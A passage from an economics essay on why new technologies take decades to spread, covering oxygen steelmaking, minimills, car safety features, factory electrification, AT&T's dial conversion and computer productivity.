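| 1975 | 62% | 82% |

Japan's larger share of steel made in oxygen furnaces in 1970 can be explained by its faster growth, even though the Americans had done more to abandon old furnaces. Between 1960 and 1970, Japan's steel output rose from 22 million to 93 million metric tons, while American output rose from 90 million to 119 million. If each country had made all its additional steel in oxygen furnaces and kept making its 1960 tonnage as before, the oxygen share in 1970 would have been 79% in Japan and 27% in the United States. The actual shares were 79% and 48%.

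(Japan did close most of its open hearths in those years, but new electric furnaces made up for the lost tonnage.)

So growth was enough to produce Japan's high share, while the United States had to replace a lot of working equipment to reach its own. Tarr cites supporting evidence from Meyer and Herregat's study of eleven countries. Its strongest positive finding was that countries with faster-growing steel industries adopted the oxygen furnace faster.

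### Whether the big American producers were slow

The economists Walter Adams and Joel Dirlam argued in 1966 that the largest American steelmakers had failed to innovate. McLouth, a small company in Michigan, started using an oxygen furnace in 1954. United States Steel and Bethlehem, the two largest producers, followed about ten years later. In the meantime, the industry added roughly 40 million tons of open-hearth capacity.

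Dilley and McBride, who worked for United States Steel, replied in 1967 that the new furnaces were attractive where a company needed new facilities, but did not justify scrapping modern open hearths. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the cost estimates above support them. The first Austrian vessels also held only about 35 tons, so large producers could reasonably doubt that the process would work at the scale they needed. Maddala and Knight, whom Tarr also cites, thought the process was not commercially proven before 1959.

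This justifies keeping existing open hearths, but not building new ones. Tarr argues that companies should have considered the oxygen furnace by 1956, after four years of commercial use, and that no one should have built new open hearths after that. American steelmaking capacity grew by about half during the 1950s, and more than half of that growth came before 1956. By Tarr's standard, many of the open hearths that Adams and Dirlam criticized were reasonable investments when companies ordered them, but many later ones were not.

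Tarr tries to separate the two decisions by dividing the growth in each country's oxygen-furnace output by the growth in its total steel output. The US ratio was 132% for 1956–64 and 356% for 1964–74, the highest in his sample in both periods. He concludes that American managers made more efficient decisions than managers elsewhere.

The numbers don't fully refute Adams and Dirlam. A figure of 356% means that oxygen-furnace output grew by 3.56 tons for every ton of total growth, so it is high partly because total growth was low. Tarr admits that replacement inflates the measure. The measure also doesn't capture the mistake at issue, because a company that scrapped an ancient open hearth in 1958 and built a new one of the same size would not have changed the figure.

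Comparing whole companies is also misleading, because one company might own a nearly new open-hearth shop in one city and a worn-out one in another. Oster (1982), in *The Diffusion of Innovation among Steel Firms*, therefore looks at individual plants. Using data from several large firms, she estimates the oxygen furnace's productivity and compares how quickly plants and firms adopted it. If Salter's rule explains the delay, a company should convert its plants at different times, starting with those that have the oldest furnaces or the fastest-growing markets. A company that was merely slow would be late even at plants where replacement was clearly profitable.

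Two steelmakers in Hamilton, Ontario, show why existing equipment matters. Dofasco, the smaller company, opened North America's first oxygen furnace in 1954. Stelco had a much larger investment in open hearths and waited until the early 1970s to install one. The two companies bought and sold in much the same markets, so ignorance of the process is unlikely to explain the gap.

The Soviet Union kept its old open-hearth furnaces and also planned to add more. Its plants first made steel commercially by a modified oxygen process in 1956, yet the seven-year plan for 1959–65 devoted 79% of new steelmaking capacity to open hearths. According to a Soviet steel expert whom Tarr quotes, Khrushchev was saying by January 1962 that oxygen furnaces would save six million roubles of investment for each million tons of yearly capacity, and over a million roubles in operating costs. These are savings on new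 plants, so Salter's rule doesn't justify forgoing them. Tarr blames central planning and government ownership, though his regressions can't show which mattered more.

The large American producers look sensible for keeping their recent open hearths into the 1960s, but less sensible for building more of them in the late 1950s. The additional building left them with more furnaces that were rational to keep, because an open hearth built in 1958 was still nearly new in 1965.

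Continuous casting, the steel industry's next big change, let producers pour molten steel directly into semi-finished shapes instead of casting ingots and rolling them. Tarr reports that the case for replacing working equipment was stronger for continuous casting than it had been for the oxygen furnace. But the method couldn't yet handle some kinds of steel, and he cites an estimate that as much as half of American carbon steel might continue to need the old process. As with hybrid corn in dry regions, adoption was limited as well as delayed.

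### Minimills and the closing of weak plants

A minimill melts scrap in an electric furnace, so it doesn't need the blast furnaces and coke ovens of an integrated steelworks. In *Reallocation and Technology* (2015), Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker attribute about a third of the rise in the American steel industry's productivity between 1963 and 2002 to minimills displacing integrated production. They used data on individual plants.

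Their other main finding is that competition from minimills shifted output among the integrated plants, which substantially raised the productivity of this older part of the industry. Its average productivity could rise even if no individual plant improved. Suppose three old plants of equal size have running costs of $57, $59 and $62 a ton, and the price falls to $60.19. The third plant closes, and the average running cost of the old plants drops from $59.33 to $58.

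The simple cost formula, c(t) = c_old[1 − sD(t)], leaves this out because it holds the old method's cost constant. If the least efficient plants close first, early replacements save more per ton than later ones. The remaining plants are also harder to displace because their costs are closer to those of the new plants. As a result, more of the fall in average cost comes in the early years, and the rest takes longer.

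The one-third figure probably understates the minimill's contribution, because without competition from minimills, some of the weakest integrated plants would presumably have stayed open longer. Even so, the minimill took decades to have its large effect on the industry, partly because the integrated plants had already paid for their equipment.

### How long a safety feature takes to reach most cars

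Cars give a cleaner measure of stock turnover than steel plants do, because there are hundreds of millions of them, their ages are on record, and owners replace them one at a time. A car sold without side airbags will almost certainly never get them, so the feature spreads only as new cars enter the fleet and old ones leave it.

The Highway Loss Data Institute, an American organisation that analyses insurance data, regularly forecasts how many registered vehicles will have particular safety features. Its *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) notes that a new feature typically takes decades to reach most vehicles on the road. According to institute figures published in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, side airbags took 10 years to become available in 25% of registered vehicles and 15 years to reach 50%. The institute expected them to take 31 years to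 reach 95%.

Counts of cars with a feature "available" can include cars on which it was only an option, so fewer cars may actually have it. The institute's *Predicted availability and prevalence of safety features on registered vehicles* (2020) covers both measures.

A feature spreads much faster through new-car sales than through the whole fleet. Suppose the fleet stays the same size and every car lasts exactly 20 years. Suppose also that a new feature's share of sales rises steadily from zero to 100% over ten years and then stays there.

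| Years after first sale | Share of new cars with the feature | Share of all cars with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 100% | 25% |
| 15 | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 100% | 75% |
| 25 | 100% | 94% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

After five years, half of new cars have the feature, but only one in sixteen cars on the road does, because each year's sales replace only 5% of the fleet and most cars sold in the early years lacked it. By the time every new car has the feature, three quarters of the fleet still doesn't.

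The example matches side airbags exactly at 10 and 15 years, though partly by luck, since side airbags may not have followed the same path in new sales. The example reaches 95% after about 25 years, while the institute's figure is 31 years. We would expect this gap if some cars last well beyond 20 years.

Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent skids, took 16 years to reach 25% of vehicles, according to Automotive Fleet, and the institute expected it to need only four more to reach 50%. That is close to the fastest increase that new-car sales alone can produce, so most new cars must have had the feature by then. The magazine also reports the institute's warning that federal mandates and safety ratings can speed up a feature's arrival in new models but have little effect on cars already on the road.

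Even after a mandate takes full effect, a safety feature can take many years to reach nearly all cars on the road. Federal rules have required rear cameras on all new cars since May 2018, but the institute expects them to reach 95% of registered vehicles only in 2039, about 21 years after the deadline. That estimate comes from a later set of forecasts reported by Automotive Fleet, which also has blind-spot monitoring reaching 95% in 2043 and automatic emergency braking in 2045.

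Recent fleet data help explain these dates. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) reports 289 million vehicles in operation, just over 16 million new registrations in 2024 and a scrappage rate of 4.5%. New vehicles therefore made up about 5.5% of the fleet, and the fleet grew by about 1%. Mobility Global's *U.S. Vehicle Sales Unlikely to Regain Pre-Pandemic Levels This Decade* (2026) forecasts sales of 16.1 million for 2026, so replacement does not seem likely to speed up soon.

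At these rates, a feature that suddenly became universal in new cars would take about 19 years to reach 95% of the fleet if owners always scrapped the oldest cars first. It would take 54 years if every car had the same chance of being scrapped regardless of its age. The forecast for rear cameras is much closer to 19 years, although they had a head start because many cars had them before 2018. The average age of cars would be just under 10 years in the first case and 18 in the second, and the actual average of 12.8 also falls between the two.

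The average age has since risen again. *New Cars Are Too Expensive* (2026), in the US edition of South Korea's *Herald Economy*, cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei for a record of 13 years in early 2026, up from 10.4 in 2008. Autosphere's *Average Vehicle Age Hits Historic Record of 12.9 Years* reports a slightly lower figure from the Auto Care Association, a trade group. A car's average life is longer than the average age of the fleet, since scrapping 4.5% of a constant fleet each year implies an average life of about 22 years.

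The Herald attributes the rise to expensive new cars, high loan rates and better durability, all of which would delay replacement under Salter's rule. SlashGear's *The Average Lifespan Of Automobiles On The Road Is Increasing* cites an average new-vehicle price of $50,000 in late 2025. At 7% interest, the first year's interest on that price is $3,500, enough to pay for many repairs. The turnover lag is therefore partly an economic choice, and forecasts such as 2039 for rear cameras will prove too early if owners keep their cars longer.

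The share of cars with a feature can also understate its effect, because people tend to drive newer cars more. If cars with emergency braking each cover more miles than other cars, their share of total miles is larger than their share of registrations. The share of miles matters more for crashes, just as the share of output matters more for average cost.

SlashGear also cites Department of Transportation figures for 2025 that put the average age of passenger cars at 14.5 years and of light trucks at 11.9. In 2000 the averages were only half a year apart, at 8.9 and 8.4. Buyers have since moved toward trucks, and S&P Global Mobility reports that the number of passenger cars has fallen below 100 million for the first time since the 1970s. Because fewer new passenger cars enter the fleet, their average age rises faster. A safety feature added to every new vehicle tomorrow would spread more quickly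 among trucks, even if owners scrapped old cars and trucks at the same rate.

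## Electric motors and telephone exchanges: redesigning the work around the machine

Factory owners who bought electric motors in the 1890s usually got only a small part of the benefit at once, unlike a car buyer, who gets the full benefit of side airbags on the day the car arrives. The rest came after they had rearranged their machines, and often only when they put up a new building. Such retooling can delay an invention's effect for decades, even when the new equipment works well and its owner can afford it.

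### A factory built around one engine

Until late in the nineteenth century, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines in most factories. As Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires*, the engine turned iron or steel line shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter countershafts and then to the machines below. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if another arrangement would have suited the work better.

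All the shafting turned from morning to night, even when few machines were running. Contemporary estimates were that turning it took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a line shaft broke down, a whole room or even the whole factory stopped. Belts between floors ran through holes in the ceilings, which helped fires spread. Because every extra length of shaft wasted power, owners had a reason to put several floors in one compact building.

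### From one motor to hundreds

Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. The simplest way to use one was to put it where the steam engine had been and leave everything else alone. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. This was sensible because the mill got cheap water power from a dam upriver and had to change only its power source. But the friction, the belts and the rows of machines remained.

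In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding recommended dividing the machines into groups, each driven by its own motor through a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, about 120 feet per motor. With this "group drive", a department could switch off its motor when it had no work, and a breakdown stopped only one group. The shafts could also point in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts from a central engine.

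"Unit drive" puts a motor on each machine and does away with the shafts. In the 1890s most engineers advised against it for all but the largest machines because it often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. The machines in a group rarely all need full power at once, so a shared motor can be fairly small, while a machine with its own motor needs one big enough for its heaviest work. By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to prevail for nearly all large tools, but as late as 1926 a General Electric engineer still thought the better choice depended on the plant.

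### Small savings on fuel, large gains in output

Salesmen at first promised lower coal bills. Group drive typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal, but Devine puts fuel or purchased power at only 0.5 to 3% of the total cost of production, so even a 25% saving would cut total costs by at most 0.75%. The whole cost of driving the machines, including equipment and maintenance, was probably closer to 5% of total cost than 10%.

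The larger benefit was that the same factory could make more. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Output had often risen by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Suppose that materials are half of a factory's costs and that electric drive lets it make 25% more with everything else unchanged. The other half of its costs is then spread over 25% more output, so the cost per unit falls by 10%, which is over thirteen times the largest fuel saving.

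With unit drive, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so workers spent less time carrying parts. Overhead cranes could run where shafts and belts had been in the way. The Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. Machines ran at a steadier speed, and operators could change the speed without leaving their work. Factories also became brighter and cleaner. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

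Crocker's figures are not a fair sample, because they came from manufacturers who were pleased enough with the results to report them to engineers. Some of these firms probably also bought new machines or moved into new buildings at the same time. The average factory may have gained less from the motors themselves.

Many of the gains were hard to get in an old building. A factory without shafting could have a lighter roof, and since wires lose little power across the length of a factory, it could spread out over a single storey. The owner of a sound four-storey mill could buy motors but would need a new building to get that layout. Keeping the mill could still be rational, for the same reason as keeping an old steel furnace. Devine reports that few manufacturers would write off working equipment early, so electric utilities found it easier to sell to firms building new plants.

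### Waiting for tools, power and new plants

Even an owner with a new building needed suitable machines. Toolmakers had always designed machines for belts. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their models to unit drive, but the engineer F. B. Duncan argued that motor and tool had to be designed for each other from the start. A 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

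Owners also needed a supply of electricity. In 1909 factories generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity. By 1919 utilities supplied 57% of it, partly because the steam turbine had made large power stations much cheaper to run. Utility power mattered most to small manufacturers that could not afford a generator. In 1905 Detroit Edison announced that it would lend customers motors and provide engineering for free, which suggests that many firms needed help to use motors well.

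David made this history well known among economists with *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He reports that electric motors provided less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery in 1899 and about half two decades later. Devine's figures agree, and some simple arithmetic on his tables for American manufacturing adds more detail:

| | Electric share of drive capacity | Other drive capacity (million horsepower) | Growth in output per hour over the previous decade | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
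|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 9.4 | 1.4% a year | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 25% | 13.9 | 1.3% a year | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 13.8 | 1.1% a year | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 9.5 | 5.6% a year | 74.5 |

A logistic curve through the 1909 and 1929 shares takes 37 years to rise from 10% to 90%, compared with about four years for hybrid corn in Iowa.

The second column shows that factories increased their steam and other non-electric drive capacity by almost half between 1899 and 1909, even as the electric share rose fivefold. Over the next ten years, they added motors and kept nearly all of the older capacity. The older capacity then fell by nearly a third in the 1920s. So the electric share rose through additions until 1919, and large-scale replacement began about 35 years after the first motor.

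(The electric share also overstates how much of the work motors did, because unit drive needs so much spare capacity. But this can't explain why the other capacity fell.)

### The productivity surge of the 1920s

Output per hour grew about five times as fast in the 1920s as in the decade before. Output per unit of capital, which had halved since 1879, rose by half in ten years. According to the economic historians David and Wright, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades.

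The rising share of electric motors doesn't by itself explain when labour productivity grew. The share rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919 and by 25 points in the following decade. If each factory's output per worker rose by 25% when it switched to electric drive, the switch would have raised average labour productivity by about 6% in each decade. Productivity actually rose by 12% in the first decade and 72% in the second.

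Unit drive could explain the difference, if factories used their motors mainly to turn shafts before the war and mainly to drive single machines after it. Nobody collected statistics on this, so Devine infers it from the engineers' debates, the slow redesign of machine tools and the late arrival of utility power. His figures also show that drive capacity per unit of capital fell slightly between 1909 and 1919 and then rose by 36% in the 1920s, as one would expect if owners were replacing shared motors with individual ones. Part of the rise occurred because factories that bought their electricity no longer needed their own generators, and so had less capital. The ratio kept rising until the late 1940s, so unit drive was probably still spreading long after the surge.

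The size of the surge is harder to explain. Even if every factory had switched during the 1920s and gained 30%, that would explain less than half of the growth in output per hour. Either a full redesign brought much larger gains than Crocker's manufacturers reported, or the surge had other important causes.

Several things could explain the faster productivity growth. One is that 1919 was a bad starting year, with major strikes and factories still converting from war production. But growth over the whole period from 1909 to 1929 was 3.3% a year, about two and a half times the earlier rate. The moving assembly line, which spread from the car industry, is another possible explanation. But productivity growth sped up in every major branch of manufacturing except transportation equipment, which was an exception only because it had already done so well in the previous decade.

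Scarcer labour is a stronger candidate because it would have affected all industries, just as electricity did. The United States restricted immigration in 1921 and again in 1924, which gave employers more reason to economise on workers. Manufacturers produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5% fewer hours of labour. The causes probably reinforced each other. Unit drive made it easier for employers to save labour, and an assembly line is much easier to set up when machines can stand anywhere.

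David and Wright compare the United States with the United Kingdom and do not attribute the American productivity surge to technology alone. Manufacturers in other countries could buy the same motors. If the motors were a sufficient explanation, productivity should have surged after a similar delay wherever factories electrified.

In *Computer and Dynamo*, David writes that people in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". He warns that the comparison with later technology has many limitations if taken literally, and he has never claimed that electricity provides an exact timetable for later inventions. He replies to sceptics more fully in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). A technology with uses throughout the economy needs new buildings, skills, forms of organisation and regulations, which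 typically take decades to put in place. In the meantime, firms lose money on approaches that fail, and their older assets become less productive. Slow growth during the changeover therefore does not show that the technology is useless, though David adds that a surge in growth is not guaranteed at the end.

David's account doesn't predict the same delay everywhere, which answers the objection about different countries but also makes the account difficult to test. A lag of 40 years fits it, and so does a lag of ten years or a technology that never produces the expected gains. The evidence from factories supports the more modest conclusion that installing a motor and reorganising the work around it were separate events, often many years apart.

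### AT&T and the switchboard

American factories had thousands of owners, and some presumably lacked money or had never seen a well-designed electric plant. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business for a century, had neither problem, yet it took a long time to replace its telephone operators with machines. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) examine why in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*.

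Almon Strowger invented the first mechanical switching system in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones thirty years later, in Norfolk, Virginia. About 32% of the company's telephones had dial service by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in 1978.

In the manual system, a light on the switchboard showed an operator that someone wanted to make a call. She asked for the number and either plugged in the connection herself or, more often, passed the call to a second operator who rang the other party. The first operator also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. Other operators looked up numbers and helped callers who had trouble. A machine that only connected calls would have left the other work undone.

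The numbering system was also a problem. In a city with several exchanges, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but they could not enter a name on a dial that had only numbers. AT&T eventually printed letters next to the digits so that callers could dial a three-character code for the exchange. Without this change, dial service might not have been possible in large cities.

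Each conversion then required new telephones and new directories. The equipment had to work with exchanges that still had operators, and sometimes it needed a new building. AT&T used newspaper announcements, films and demonstrations to teach customers to dial, and some customers resented doing work that an operator used to do for them. The local company had to hire temporary operators for jobs that would soon disappear, and then find people to maintain the machines. Its costs had shifted from wages to equipment, so it also needed regulators' approval to change its prices.

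To measure some of these changes, Feigenbaum and Gross collected conversion dates from old newspapers and matched them with census records. They compared cities of up to 100,000 people before and after conversion with cities that had not converted. The number of operators fell by about 36% (they describe their logarithmic estimate of 0.44 as nearly 50%). Conversion also raised the number of electrical engineers by about 14% and managers by about 9%, and reduced the number of electricians by a tenth. These figures cover only staffing and can't show which change delayed AT&T the longest. The evidence on numbering, billing and equipment comes from company documents.

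### Why converting one task may not pay

Feigenbaum and Gross use a small model to explain how connections between tasks can block automation. Suppose a telephone company has ten activities, such as billing and directory service, that each depend on call switching. Each activity costs $100 when everything is done manually. Automating the switching saves $5 on each activity, and automating the activity itself saves another $5. But if only one of the two is automated, the activity costs an extra $8.

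If the company automates only the switching, each activity costs $103 instead of $100, even though the switching itself becomes cheaper. If it automates everything, each activity costs $90, but the company has to pay for eleven conversions at once. If those conversions cost too much, it is better off keeping manual methods until the machines improve or the business grows.

The Internal Revenue Service had similar difficulties when it began processing tax returns by computer in the 1960s. It had to introduce a new system for identifying taxpayers and move work from local branches to central offices.

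It is less clear how much of AT&T's first thirty years the model explains. Early mechanical switches weren't good enough for AT&T's purposes. The company's own trials in the early 1900s produced no material savings or improvement in service, and machines did not match operators in speed and accuracy until about 1917. At least part of the delay was therefore ordinary product development, and 1889 is too early a date for an invention that could serve a large city network.

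However, AT&T's engineers inspected automatic exchanges run by independent companies in Chicago, Dayton, Grand Rapids and other cities as early as 1904. The machines were evidently good enough for some city customers. Many independents had entered the business only after Bell's patents expired in 1894, so they probably had smaller manual systems to adapt. Their earlier adoption of automatic exchanges is consistent with the model.

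### Large cities first

Once AT&T had a workable system, it still needed almost 60 years to finish the job. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of this to the size of local markets. In a network with Q subscribers, the number of possible connections is

Q(Q − 1)/2.

With 10,000 subscribers, there are about 50 million possible connections. With 100,000, there are about 5 billion. If the cost of manual service depends on the number of possible connections, a city with ten times as many subscribers costs about a hundred times as much to serve. Let k be the yearly saving from automation per possible connection and F the yearly cost of the new equipment. Automation then pays when kQ²/2 is greater than F, or when

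Q > √(2F/k).

Because of the square root, the break-even size falls slowly as the machines get better. Bringing it down from 100,000 subscribers to 2,000 takes a 2,500-fold improvement in k/F. If savings were proportional to the number of subscribers, a 50-fold improvement would be enough. The improvement actually needed must have been smaller than 2,500-fold, because a small exchange also needs less equipment.

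Larger cities tended to convert sooner, which fits this explanation. By 1940, conversion had at least begun in 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample, 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Cities where more young women already had jobs did not convert sooner, so a general shortage of potential operators doesn't seem to have determined the order.

The formula looks exaggerated, because operators handle actual calls and most possible connections never occur. Between 1902 and 1917, before AT&T began to automate, the number of telephones in the United States grew almost fivefold, but the industry's employees per million calls fell from 15.5 to 12.0. Costs may still have risen in the largest cities, but costs that rose with the square of the network's size would probably have affected the national figures.

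Very small exchanges may not fit the formula either. Some independent companies bought Strowger's equipment for rural exchanges because they struggled to staff them around the clock. A village with few calls at night still needs an operator awake to connect them, so automation can save a lot per call. AT&T automated its small exchanges last, but a lack of potential savings may not be why.

In most of the smaller cities, everyone switched to dial service at the same moment. National adoption rose gradually because cities with markets of different sizes converted in different years. The initial work on switches and numbering was close to a pure delay, since it held back all of AT&T's exchanges together. The Depression and wartime limits on copper slowed national adoption further.

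The date of the last conversion can also exaggerate the lag. About 2,000 people lived on Catalina Island when its exchange closed. Half of AT&T's telephones had dial service by about the mid-1930s, less than 20 years after the conversion in Norfolk.

### What AT&T's delay rules out

A lack of information or money, or trouble with suppliers, can explain little of AT&T's delay, although economists often explain slow adoption this way. AT&T had been testing automatic switches since the early 1900s, it had ready access to capital, and its subsidiary Western Electric made its equipment. These obstacles may well matter for other companies, but a long lag alone is not evidence that the owners were ignorant or short of cash.

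AT&T's headquarters had good information, but regional operating companies decided when to convert their own exchanges. AT&T had to persuade managers who doubted that the machines would be reliable or save money, so treating AT&T as a single decision-maker is somewhat simplified.

AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, and the lack of competition may have slowed it. But Feigenbaum and Gross point out that regulators limited its profits to a percentage of its capital, which gave it a reason to spend money on equipment instead of wages. They also note that state-run telephone services took about as long. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia also opened its first in 1912 but kept manual exchanges until 1991. These services faced little competition either, so the comparison is weaker evidence against monopoly as a cause of the delay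 than against American regulation.

Competition might even have slowed AT&T down. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a study of cement plants by Macher, Miller and Osborne, in which plants with more competitors were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns. A plant with more competitors sells less cement, so it has fewer tons over which to spread the cost of a new kiln. Telephone companies sharing a city could have faced the same problem, since each would have had fewer subscribers to pay for the new switches.

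## Computers in firms: investment that the statistics miss

When AT&T replaced its operators with automatic switches, it also had to pay for new directories, billing changes and lessons in dialling. Companies that computerised their offices had similar costs. National accounts count a computer as investment, but they treat most of the work of reorganising around it as a running expense. The need to reorganise may have meant that computers took years to make companies more productive, and the accounting may have caused official figures to misstate productivity in the meantime.

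### The Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a line David later adapted to describe the dynamos of 1900. David recalls that Solow's offhand comment became, almost overnight, the leading economic puzzle of the late twentieth century.

Labour productivity in American business grew by about 3.1% a year between 1950 and 1972, but by only 1.3% a year between 1972 and 1988 and 0.8% a year between 1988 and 1996. Total factor productivity grew by just 0.1% a year between 1988 and 1996. Meanwhile, the stock of computer hardware, adjusted for quality, grew by about 17% a year between 1987 and 1993, and the stock of software by 15%.

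US labour productivity growth then picked up to nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, before slowing again. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, reports that productivity growth fell after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries.

The economist Daniel Sichel offered a simple answer to the puzzle in 1997, which was that companies still didn't have many computers. By his estimates, hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and software 0.7%. An input's contribution to growth is roughly its share of income times its own growth rate, so the two together added

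0.9% × 0.17 + 0.7% × 0.15 = 0.26%

a year to output. Even very fast growth in computers couldn't do much for the economy while they were such a small part of it.

David accepts the arithmetic but correctly objects that it doesn't explain the collapse in total factor productivity growth. However, the collapse began around the early 1970s, well before most office workers had a computer, so a slow response to computers can't be the main reason either. That slow response could only explain why computers took so long to bring growth back.

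### Leaving the mainframe

The best evidence on what slowed companies down comes from a change of computer system around 1990. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, use "co-invention" for the experimenting users must do before a new technology is worth much to them. This form of complementary investment can be expensive. Hardware had typically taken up only a fifth to a quarter of a large computer centre's budget.

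In the 1980s, large organisations ran their payrolls, accounts and reservations on mainframes, which did nearly all the computing centrally. Mainframes were powerful and reliable but hard for employees to use. A manager who wanted to know which salespeople were behind a fall in sales might have to wait for a specialist to write a program. Client/server systems were meant to fix this by dividing the work between personal computers on people's desks (the clients) and shared machines that held the data (the servers). Technologists expected organisations to switch quickly.

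Bresnahan and Greenstein followed 12,545 sites that had a mainframe in 1989, more than half of all such sites in the United States. By the end of 1994, 7,515 of them (60%) had acquired some server-type hardware, but only 1,857 (15%) had got rid of their last mainframe. Engineers may have used some of this hardware as desktop machines rather than servers, and a stricter definition lowers the 60% to 42%. Around 2,500 sites dropped out of the survey, so a few more may have switched without being counted.

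As with electric motors, companies added new machines before replacing old ones. Total mainframe capacity was still growing in 1994, though more slowly, because companies tended to put new applications on servers and leave old ones on mainframes. When they did move an important application, they often ran both systems for months in case the new one failed.

If the benefits of switching determined when sites switched, those with the most complicated systems should have switched first, because their employees had the most to complain about. If the cost of co-invention determined the timing, those sites should have switched last, because they had the most to redesign.

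Sites that used their computers for scientific calculation, which involves few other people's jobs, were the quickest to start. Their expected wait was over 25% shorter than that of sites that wrote much of their own database and communications software. Oil, chemical and electrical equipment companies started early, while banks, insurers and state governments started late.

Bresnahan and Greenstein conclude that the sites with the most to gain in the long run were the slowest to switch. They infer the gains from how complicated the sites were and how unhappy their users seemed, but didn't measure them. Early client/server systems were also less reliable than mainframes, and a bank can't tolerate failures as easily as a research laboratory can. Some of the slow sites may have been right to think they had little to gain yet in 1990.

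The study is more convincing on what did not cause the delay. Sites that relied on the mainframe maker's own software started later but were not clearly slower to finish, which is evidence against the common view that IBM and the other makers caused the delay by locking customers in. Software from small independent firms did hold up the finish, because those firms often had too few customers to make a new version worthwhile. Complicated sites with a lot of home-made software also started later but did not finish later. This counts against the view that computer departments caused the delay to protect their own importance, since a department that wanted to keep its mainframe would presumably have resisted hardest at the end.

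An organisation's size didn't matter much either, unlike with the telephone exchanges, where large cities went first. The lag varied mainly because organisations used their computers differently.

### Returns over one year and over seven

If companies need years to reorganise around their computers, the benefit should look larger when measured over longer periods. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, tested this with data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. They compared growth in each firm's computer capital with growth in its output and productivity, first over one-year periods and then over longer ones.

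Over one year, computers contributed about as much to a firm's output as an ordinary investment would. Over five to seven years, they contributed up to five times as much. For example, if a firm's computers cost it 1% of its output each year, adding 10% more of them should raise output by about 0.1% at a normal return. Over the longer periods, the same increase went with a rise of up to 0.5%.

Computers can't plausibly be that much better than every other investment, or firms would have bought far more of them. More likely, the measured return on computers includes the return on other things that firms paid for at the same time, such as training and redesigned jobs. If so, the fivefold figure is the return on the whole package, which cost much more than the computers alone.

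Errors in the data could produce a similar pattern without any lag. One year's change in a firm's computer stock is small, so counting errors can swamp it and make computers look less useful than they are. The change over seven years is larger, so the errors matter less. If computer growth varies independently from year to year, the error variance would have to be 14 times the true one-year variance to create a fivefold difference between one-year and seven-year estimates. The true contribution would then be 15 times the one-year estimate, which is hard to believe. So errors may account for part of the increase, but probably not most of it.

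It is harder to rule out that successful firms simply buy more computers. A firm that grows quickly because it has good managers may also computerise quickly, and over seven years its growth and computerisation will look closely connected. Some of the gains may also have come at the expense of competitors, and these would add less to national productivity than to the firm's.

Still, the firm data suggest that computers were useful. An earlier study, *Is Information Systems Spending Productive?*, found that a dollar of computer capital added more to large firms' output than a dollar of other capital did. The firms it covered produced about $1.8 trillion of output in the United States in 1991, so the finding does not rest on a few unusual cases.

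### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) show in *The Productivity J-Curve* how a firm's years of reorganising can also make productivity growth look too low at first and too high later.

Statisticians calculate total factor productivity growth by taking the growth of output and subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. Write g_Y for the growth of measured output and X for the combined contribution of the labour and capital that they count. The official figure is

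g_Y − X.

Now suppose firms also produce something that nobody counts, namely new processes and skills. Let V be the value of what they build in a year and U the stock they have built up so far. Both belong in a full calculation, V as an output and U as an input. If V is small compared with measured output, the full calculation is approximately

g_Y + s_V·g_V = X + s_U·g_U + g_A.

Here g_A is true total factor productivity growth, and g_V and g_U are the growth rates of V and U. The weight s_V is the value of V as a share of measured output, and s_U is the income that the stock U earns, as a share of the same output. Rearranging gives the official figure:

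g_Y − X = g_A + s_U·g_U − s_V·g_V.

The last term is large at the start, when firms are putting a growing share of their resources into building processes. The stock of processes is still too small to add much to sales, so official growth is too low. Later, the building levels off and the last term shrinks towards zero, while the stock keeps growing and adding to sales. Official growth is then too high, because statisticians count the extra sales but not the asset that produces them. Once U and V both stop growing, the error in the growth rate disappears, even if firms still spend heavily on maintaining their processes.

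A small example shows the size of these effects. A company has 100 workers, who each make one unit of goods a year. It installs a new computer system and assigns some of them to redesign how the others work. Each year a worker spends on this creates process capital worth one unit, which doesn't wear out and raises the output of goods by 0.2 units a year from the following year on. The cost of the computers is small enough to ignore.

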